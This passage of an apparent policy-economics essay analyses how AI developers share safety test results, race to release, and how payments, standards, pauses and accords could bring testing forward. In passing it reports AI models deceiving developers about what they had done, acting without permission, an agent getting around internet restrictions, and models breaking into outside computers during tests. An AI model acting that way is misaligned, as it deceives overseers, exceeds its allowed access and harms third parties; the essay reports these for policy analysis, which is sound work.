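Clauses like these could even encourage testing. Anthropic has promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations in some cases where it is confident that competitors are doing the same. A rival that wants Anthropic to hold back therefore has a reason to run tests and publish the results, whereas the usual worry is that a firm gains nothing from sharing its results.

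### The delays of 2026

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own tests went badly. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

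As in the model of a firm without rivals, the test flagged the product and the firm shelved it. But shelving it probably cost OpenAI much less than a whole period of sales. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI hoped to use the same underlying model for later versions. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the shelved model. Shelving it may have been both the safer and the more profitable choice, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted.

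A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models after an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. Because the pause was a response to an incident, it was more like withdrawing a product after seeing how it behaves in use than testing one before release, though no customer was using the models.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest AI model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.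 On that measure, a six-week delay gave up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

The true cost is smaller because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, so the rise may have had other causes, but it does not support the idea that slowing down lowers a developer's share price.

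Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become, which is not the same as matching the delay. Of the models in this area, models of pacing come closest to what Anthropic did. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, a leader may slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't, when the danger is great enough. But in that model the firms lose everything in a disaster, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was responding to such a risk, to public pressure or to the prospect of regulation.

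Some safety work has also moved earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that would find as many ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders in its reward programme. It finished on October 6, 2026, almost three months before its target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A firm hoping to use a rival's methods would have had no reason to finish early.

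Much of the new spending is also on things rivals cannot share. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing. Another developer could copy the method but would still have to pay for the computing to monitor its own models.

### Whether one disclosure led to the next

The disclosures of summer 2026 are the best evidence that one developer's bad news leads others to check their own systems. KTVU reported the dates.

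| Developer | Announcement | Days after OpenAI's | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | 0 | Hugging Face had detected a break-in |
| Anthropic | July 30 | 9 | A review of 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | August 5 | 15 | A cybersecurity test by an outside firm, Irregular |
| Google | September 18 | 59 | A newspaper's inquiry |

Anthropic's case is the most suggestive. The company could have searched its old test runs for break-ins by Claude at any time, so the gap of only nine days was probably not a coincidence. The date Anthropic ordered the review would settle whether OpenAI's news prompted it. If Anthropic ordered it before Hugging Face detected its intruder, the news cannot have been the cause.

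The link is weaker for Meta because an outside firm was running the test, and testers who work for several developers can pass on a warning without any public announcement. Google's case is evidence against a link. Its model had broken into three companies in May, but Google said nothing publicly until September, two months after OpenAI's announcement. Google may have run checks in the meantime, but its rivals' openness did not lead it to disclose the break-ins promptly.

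If OpenAI's announcement did prompt the other developers, it led to more checking, as bad news about a similar product should. But they mainly learned that their tests could reach real computers. They learned much less about whether a rival's product was safe to sell, which is the information firms wait for in the theory.

### What developers share, and when

A test result can replace a rival's test only if it arrives before the rival has finished testing. Most of the results AI developers have shared came too late for that.

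The American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's. Both companies took part voluntarily, and the arrangement depends on politics, as the reported change in the US government's attitude to British testing showed.

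In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment and safety tests on each other's models, and each relaxed some of its models' outer safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test for made-up facts.

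All six models were already on sale. The companies published the results in late August, 14 weeks after Anthropic released the newest of the six, and both had released newer models by then. So the exercise gave each developer a second set of tests, designed separately from its own. Neither could have relied on it to skip testing those models before release, although each could use the findings in its next model.

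In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Free-riding would be hardest to see in this private channel, because outsiders don't know what the members tell each other or when.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
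|---|---|---|
| Joint government tests, 2024 | The developer, then the public | Tests before release, public reports two to four weeks after |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | The two companies, then the public | Published at least 14 weeks after release |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Member companies | No public timetable |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, 2026 | Staff and the public, with some details removed | Every three to six months |

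Anthropic does not time its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them, to each model release. But it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would help someone cause harm, and a rival would often need these details to skip its own test.

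Sharing increased in the second half of 2026. In September, the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI reported that OpenAI had adopted a framework for disclosing unexpected model behaviour even before the company can explain or fix it, and had described six cases. OpenAI cautioned that the cases don't show how common such behaviour is. A rival could check its own models for the same faults, but the cases would not be evidence that those models were safe.

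Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in the same month that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027. If they agree on common tests, their results will be easier to compare, so each company will learn more from the others' tests. That would make waiting more attractive.

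Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings in which testers ran the model. If A's results are currently a poor guide to how A's own model will behave in use, they are probably a worse guide to how B's will.

### Races in the laboratory

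Researchers can observe every move in an experiment, which they can't do with real developers. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a race that Domingos and Han had run with people.

Two players each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round, without seeing the other's choice until both have decided. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each round also pays a small amount:

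- Both safe: 1.0 each
- Both unsafe: 2.0 each
- One of each: 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one

The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and the players split it if they are level. A winner that has made unsafe choices may lose everything, including its earlier payments, but a loser never faces this risk. The winner's chance of losing everything is the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

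If each player sticks to one choice throughout, the average payoffs are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, each developer does better by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. At the two higher risk levels, each does best by matching its rival, so both may develop safely or both unsafely. Choi and colleagues found the same two outcomes for firms with good tests and moderately risky products.

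Players can also switch between safe and unsafe choices during the race, which makes safety harder to sustain. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and one player makes a single unsafe choice against a rival that never does. That player has only a 10 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise wins the whole prize, so its average payoff is about 99 instead of 59. Safe play therefore depends on each player expecting the other to respond to an unsafe choice.

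Domingos and Han modeled how strategies spread through a population to predict the most common strategy at each level of risk. At 10 percent risk, the predicted strategy was to always be unsafe. At 60 percent, it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice. At 90 percent, it was to start safe and then copy the rival's last choice.

Their human players did not follow this neatly. In the comparison planned in advance, behaviour at 60 and 90 percent did not clearly differ. Other, unplanned analyses linked unsafe choices to the rival's last move, to whether the player was ahead or behind, and to the player's own first move. The link with the rival's last move is the most relevant to AI developers, since the clauses about competitors amount to a promise to respond to what a rival does.

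Pham and colleagues tested seven language models and extended the game to groups of three to five. Models that made unsafe choices about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to their rivals' moves and to being ahead or behind. Adding players did not make the models steadily more or less safe.

Group size changes the payments as well as the number of rivals. Under the rule for larger groups, each of the N players gets 4/N − 1 in a round where everyone is safe. That is 1 for two players, nothing for four and a loss of 0.2 for five. If everyone is unsafe, each gets 4/N, which is 1 more than if everyone is safe, whatever the group size.

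The results are weak evidence about strategy because some models did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested the models' understanding with 41 questions before interpreting any choices. A model could state the rules correctly and still lose track of the score or miscalculate an expected payoff. When the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic, some later choices changed, so an unsafe choice may have been a calculation error rather than a deliberate risk. They call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested.

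Neither version of the experiment can show whether firms wait for each other's tests, because the players never run a test and learn nothing about their own risk by watching a rival.

### Whether anyone is waiting for a rival's results

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has postponed a test in order to use a rival's results.

That is partly because nobody would announce it. But we also have good reason to think it is rare, at least while the product stays off the market. In the first example of firms A and B, using A's results saved B $6 million, less than Anthropic took in every two hours in the first half of 2026. Even if a new model added only a tenth of that revenue in profit, the saving would not cover the profit lost in a day's delay.

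B might instead wait to save time. If A's results also cut B's six-week test by 60 percent, B saves about three and a half weeks of testing. It finishes sooner only if the results arrive within three and a half weeks of the day it could have started. The government reports of 2024 came out two to four weeks after release, and the results from the companies' tests of each other took more than three months.

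A developer that is already selling its model loses nothing by waiting for rivals' findings, so it is more likely to free-ride. It could release after a short test and then learn what it had missed from rivals' disclosures. Anthropic's review of its old test runs partly fits this pattern, because the company found the break-ins only after they had happened and announced them only after OpenAI had announced its own, though a simpler explanation is that Anthropic had not thought to look.

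Developers do postpone tests for other reasons. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving their methods for drawing out what a model can do. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Anthropic was waiting for better results of its own, which it might do even without competitors. In 2026 it halted some evaluations after Claude's break-ins, because the tests themselves had become dangerous.

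To find free-riding, researchers would need to know when each developer's model was ready for testing, when each test was due to start, when it did, and when the developer saw a rival's results. If developers were waiting for each other, their tests would tend to begin just after a rival's results arrived, even when the model had been ready for weeks. Developers would also delay most when they expected useful results from a rival soon.

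Researchers could use the difference-in-differences method from Krieger's study of drug failures to rule out a general hurry as the reason for reduced testing. Suppose developer A publishes thorough results on biological weapons but nothing on cybersecurity. If developer B then cuts its biological testing much more than its cybersecurity testing, it probably relied on A's results. Researchers would still need the dates to show that B had waited for those results.

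Outside evaluators that work for several developers already know some of these dates, including when each company first approached them, gave them access and asked for their findings. But as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios, evaluators depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation and have to stay on good terms with them, which gives them little reason to publish a comparison.

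## Which rules and agreements would bring testing forward?

Few rules give firms that are waiting for a rival's results a reason to test first and also give firms that are racing to release a reason to keep their products in the laboratory longer.

### Paying the firm that tests

If the second firm pays the tester half of what it saves, or sc/2, both end up equally well off and neither gains by going second. In the earlier example of a fully shared $2 million test, this payment is $1 million, and each firm nets $9 million instead of the $8 million it expects when the two wait for each other.

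A payment can also lead to a test that neither firm would run alone. In the opening example, A would lose $2 million by testing, and B would then gain $4 million. If B pays A $3 million to test, each gains $1 million.

With n firms, each follower should pay the tester sc/n. If ten firms share a $2 million test in full, the other nine each pay the tester $200,000, and all ten net $9.8 million. The payment is lower if testing first brings an advantage. With two firms, it is sc/2 − m, where m is the profit the first firm to test takes from its rival.

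B's payment has to be roughly right. If B pays only $0.5 million for a fully shared $2 million test, waiting is an equilibrium again and lasts seven months on average. If B pays $1.5 million, each firm would rather be the tester, and both may pay for a full test. Mistakes of this size are likely, because A knows its own costs better than B does and gains by overstating them. B must also commit to paying before A starts, because B can read a published report for free.

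### Two laws that make followers pay

American pesticide law deals with this by limiting how rivals can use a company's test data. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company needs safety data before the Environmental Protection Agency will register its product. The company that submits the data for a new active ingredient has the sole right to rely on them for ten years. A competitor can then use the data to register its own version, but it must offer to pay the first company if fewer than 15 years have passed since the data were submitted.

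If the data owner and the competitor can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. The agency doesn't delay the competitor's product in the meantime, but a competitor that refuses to take part or to pay can lose its registration. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment.

The law doesn't say how to calculate the price, and companies have fought over both the price and the principle. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court largely let the scheme stand, though it held that the government might owe money for data that companies had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy. A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the Court upheld the arbitration procedure. In an early dispute with PPG Industries, arbitrators awarded Stauffer Chemical half of its direct testing costs plus a royalty on PPG's sales. Half the cost is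 what the formula gives for two firms with full sharing, so the royalty made testing first more attractive than it would be under the formula alone.

FIFRA discourages waiting more directly when the agency wants new tests of a pesticide already on sale. The agency sends its demand to every company that has registered the pesticide. Each company has 90 days to show that it is arranging to supply the data, either alone or by sharing the cost, and the agency can suspend the product of a company that does neither. A company gains nothing by waiting for others to run the test, because it still owes its share of the cost.

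The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and covers substances that a company makes or imports at a rate of at least one tonne a year. Companies that register the same substance have to submit their main data jointly. A newcomer must ask the European Chemicals Agency whether anyone has already registered the substance, and it may not repeat a test on vertebrate animals that another company has done. The companies must try to agree on a fair division of the costs. If they cannot agree, the agency can let the newcomer rely on the animal tests, and the tests' owner can claim a share of the cost in a national court. A 2016 regulation requires companies to itemise their costs and makes equal shares the fallback, which with full sharing means each company pays sc/n.

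By the last of the main deadlines, in May 2018, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for more than 21,000 substances. That is about four per substance, so companies shared a great deal of data. However, the agency's checks found that many registrations lacked required safety information. We also can't tell from the totals whether compensation made anyone test sooner, because the law set the dates.

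Both laws deal with products that are chemically the same, so one company's result holds for another's product, but AI models are only partly alike. In the opening example, B would pay $5 million for an equal share of the $10 million test and would lose $1 million by using A's result. An AI version of these laws would have to base the payment on what B saves, and arbitrators would have to estimate s.

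A legal duty to test would also be necessary, because otherwise firm B could read firm A's report, pay nothing and release its model. With such a duty, a regulator could let everyone read a test result but count it towards the requirement only for firms that had paid.

### Public money and shared testers

A government could also pay part of the cost of the test. If it covers half of a $2 million test for whichever firm runs it, the average wait in the two-firm contest falls from 15 months to just under seven. Each firm expects $9 million, the same as with a payment between the firms, but taxpayers spend $1 million and some of the delay remains.

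Subsidies make more sense for tests whose benefits go mainly to the public. In an earlier example, a second, independent test cost $2 million and prevented $4.2 million of expected damage, but saved the firm only about $1.3 million. A subsidy of $0.75 million would be enough to make the firm buy the test. A rival would have little reason to pay for it, because the people who gain are not rivals.

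Firms could also pay a common tester, such as a public laboratory funded by a levy. If A and B each contribute $1 million and the laboratory starts at once, each nets $9 million and they don't have to settle who goes first. But one laboratory may miss the same faults in every firm's product, so firms should still run their own tests.

A tester also needs a reason to do the job well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators and every AI company must hire one. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see its choice before they decide how safely to behave.

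Suppose good methods cost a regulator an extra $1 million, and the government pays a $3 million bounty for each unsafe company the regulator catches. A regulator with good methods may earn no bounties, because companies that expect to be caught behave safely. It would then be $1 million worse off than a regulator that did nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. If that fee is also $3 million, a good regulator keeps $2 million after its costs, and a bad one loses the fee if the government discovers its failure. The government would have to discover more than a third of such failures to make good methods more profitable than bad ones, so it still needs skilled staff of its own.

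The scheme can also slow companies down when the risk is low, especially if the fees are generous. It assumes that good regulators detect enough to change companies' behaviour, which is uncertain for dangers nobody yet knows how to test for.

### A standard or a fixed delay

None of these payments stops a race. In the earlier undercutting example, competition shortened testing from six months to three. If a regulator required the level of safety that takes six months of testing to reach, neither firm could release sooner to get ahead of the other. One would still release first, but together they would earn $70 million instead of $40 million.

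Suppose the regulator instead requires a month's wait between finishing a product and releasing it, and forbids any changes during that month. The rule doesn't change what a firm earns by going first or second, so the undercutting still stops at three months. The firms finish then and release at four months, so the public gets the same product a month later.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two competing firms and finds that a minimum quality standard corrects early release more fully than a tax on expected harm. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first, towards a maximum of 1. Better systems do less harm, and the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market in the main example. Without regulation, the firms release at time 0.38, when quality is 0.32. The best time for society is 2.64, when quality is 0.93, and a minimum standard set at that level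 achieves it. A tax equal to the expected harm delays release only to 0.78, because firms still gain from being first, and it closes 54 percent of the welfare gap between the unregulated and best outcomes.

Qi argues that a mandatory delay is worse than no rule. With a delay of 0.19, firms would finish the product at 0.19 so that they could still release it at 0.38, and quality would drop to 0.17. The argument depends on firms being unable to change the product during the review. Qi accepts that a delay could improve quality if firms could keep working on their models while they waited.

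But the freeze alone doesn't produce the result. In Qi's equations, the delay reduces the profits from going first and going second by the same proportion, so the two are still equal at the same moment. The firms should still finish at 0.38, and then release at 0.57 with unchanged quality. The proof reaches this condition and then states the earlier date without deriving it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it is marked "preliminary and incomplete" on its first page.

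Lifting the freeze may not help much either. If a firm can start the delay whenever it likes and keep developing, it can announce its model at 0.19 and release it at 0.38, just as it would have without the rule. The delay then matters only if it is longer than the firms' original development time, or if the regulator does not let it start until the model is finished.

A review period during which a firm can't change its model can still lower quality if the firm has a release deadline. If a firm must release before June because a rival's next model will take most of its customers then, a six-week review forces it to stop work six weeks sooner. A regulator can limit the damage by letting firms fix faults during the review and retesting whatever they change.

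Minimum standards have problems of their own. Qi assumes that further development always makes a model safer, but it may also make the model more capable of causing harm. The regulator must also be able to measure safety. Qi points out that Europe's standards bodies have repeatedly been late writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay.

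### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator first choose between allowing full release and requiring a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would either allow a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

This example shows why the regulator should set the size of the trial. Suppose an answer about the product's safety is worth $10 million, and releasing the product untested to everyone would do $20 million of expected harm. The chance of getting an answer is the square root of the share of users in the trial. The best trial then covers about 6 percent of users and has a 25 percent chance of getting an answer. A developer that counts only $8 million of the harm would include 39 percent of users. That trial is more likely to give an answer, but it does so much harm that society would be better off with no trial.

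A tax could in principle bring the developer down to 6 percent, but to set the tax, the regulator would have to know the developer's private estimate of the risk, as with liability. A limit on the number of users works without that knowledge.

Britain's financial regulator has let firms try out products on a limited scale since 2015, in what it calls a regulatory sandbox. Guerreiro and colleagues say that more than 50 regulators now do something similar. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes and, separately, for tests in real-world conditions. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026) finds it unclear how the two sets of rules fit together and calls on the European Commission to clarify them.

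Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their advice. In the 2023 version of their paper, they found that regulatory approval was not enough by itself and recommended compulsory trials together with liability for harm. Both versions leave out rival firms. If a regulator accepted firm A's trial as evidence about firm B's product, B would have a reason to let A apply first, as makers of medical devices do. A two-stage rule might therefore also have to make B pay A.

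### Why each firm wants to stop second

Firms could also agree among themselves to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that must each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

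If each firm could see immediately that the other had stopped, the technology would never advance beyond a certain level. At that level, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Each firm knows this, so it can stop without fear that the other will carry on.

The trouble begins when news travels slowly. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In one of the paper's examples, a period of development raises a firm's own profit by about 65 percent and cuts its rival's by about 22 percent. If a period is a year, the disaster rate is one a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year, and the discount rate is 0.1. The formulas then give these values, as multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

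| What the firm does | News takes a year on average | News takes a month on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the same time as its rival | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Stops once it learns that its rival has | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Stops first | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Races forever, as does its rival | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A firm does much better by stopping first than by racing forever, but better still by stopping second. The firms are therefore in a war of attrition, as in the test-sharing contest, except that they are waiting for each other to stop developing. The sooner news arrives, the less a firm gains by holding out. In this example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

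Faster news can also do harm when each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If the two have agreed to stop on a certain date, either can secretly carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. When proof comes quickly, a firm loses little by checking this way, so it is more tempted to break the agreement. But quick news also makes it safer to stop first, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon follow.

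Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Which of the two effects is stronger then depends on how long news takes to arrive. If it takes more than about 2.3 years, stopping together on an agreed date is an equilibrium, but so is racing. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the firms race in every equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

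With these numbers, faster news does harm only if firms estimate that chance at between about 7 and 12 percent. If they estimate it at 50 percent and news takes a month, two willing firms have at most a 0.3 percent chance of both racing forever. This is a reason to build trust alongside monitoring, but only a weak reason to avoid monitoring.

### Letting rivals see hidden progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's later model of pacing, firms can slow down and speed up again. Earlier news of a rival's progress can only help in this model, because it leaves firms less time to build a lead in secret. If safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained development, a firm can use six months of secrecy to gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which it keeps until a disaster.

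Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each firm, such as METR, could shorten the period of secrecy. Firms would gain from committing to this in advance, because each could then trust the other's restraint. An evaluator can't help if the danger is so small that both firms prefer racing to pacing, and isn't needed if the danger is so great that firms keep to the safe pace even when secrecy lasts a long time. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the speed of that research give up less growth. Funding shared safety research could therefore support an agreement as well as make products safer.

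Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. How much this helps depends on what the evaluators are allowed to tell competitors. An evaluator that reports only to its host company can find faults, but it doesn't shorten the delay that matters in the model.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

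In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any model that fails. Other developers would be told, so that they could pause work on similar models. The developers would investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work once they met agreed safety thresholds.

A pause by both firms would make faults less costly to report. In an earlier example, publishing a fault cost A $3 million. If $2 million of that came from customers who moved to B, the pause would reduce the cost to about $1 million. The scheme also treats A's failure as evidence about similar models, which is a good reason for B to stop and check its own.

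The scheme works less well if developers can choose what to test. A firm has a reason not to look for failures if it expects that finding one would halt its work. A firm that is behind might welcome a failure, since it would halt the leader too. *Response to coordinated pausing* supports the idea but argues that it leaves feasibility problems unsolved, and that developers who fear falling behind will want clear reasons to take part.

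American competition law is another obstacle. According to Lawfare, if a court treated a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, the pause would be illegal per se, meaning that the court would not weigh its safety benefits. A looser promise between developers carries less legal risk but gives rivals less reason to rely on it. A law requiring the pause would remove much of this difficulty, since developers would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

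Anthropic has called for a coordinated, externally verifiable way to slow or pause AI development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it would apply if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage the consequences. Developers could disagree about whether that condition had been met, because it describes a general danger rather than a failed test.

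### What is already in place

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a minimum standard. Qi summarises its main duties. Makers of high-risk systems must show that their systems meet the requirements before selling them. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, which the law identifies by the amount of computing used in training, must test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

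China requires generative AI services to pass a security assessment before release. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose information but sets no minimum level of safety. Disclosure can help outsiders spot a firm that skimps on safety, but publishing faults can lead firms to release earlier, as in the models of preemption above.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In Qi's model, a promise without a penalty leaves the release date at 0.38, while a binding one can move it to 2.40. The auditors could still help enforce the accord if they publish enough for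 rivals and customers to punish a company that breaks its word.

None of these measures makes a firm pay for using a rival's test. This probably matters little at present, since there is no public evidence that AI developers wait for each other's results. It would matter more if the law required every developer to run the same expensive tests and accepted one developer's results as evidence about another's model.

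### The case against mandates

A compulsory test costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one. A $10 million test would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would take half the annual revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales, and the start-up might never enter the market. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention, including the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, warn that intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

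In some models of racing, having fewer competitors is an advantage. In Qi's main example, a third firm would bring the release forward from 0.38 to about 0.17, assuming the first to release still keeps 70 percent of the market. But a rule that drives out small firms also raises prices and removes developers who might have found better safety methods. A regulator can reduce the burden by exempting less capable models, or by paying for tests that small firms can't afford.

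Firms can also respond to strict rules in one region by releasing elsewhere first. Suppose the region provides a fifth of a developer's sales. Holding a model back there for six weeks costs the developer only a fifth of what a worldwide delay would, and firms keep competing everywhere else. The region's own users are still safer, because they get the model after other people have tried it. The region free-rides on live experience in countries with looser rules, so each government has some reason to let another's citizens go first. Going later offers no protection against a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because the harm would cross borders wherever the developer had released it.
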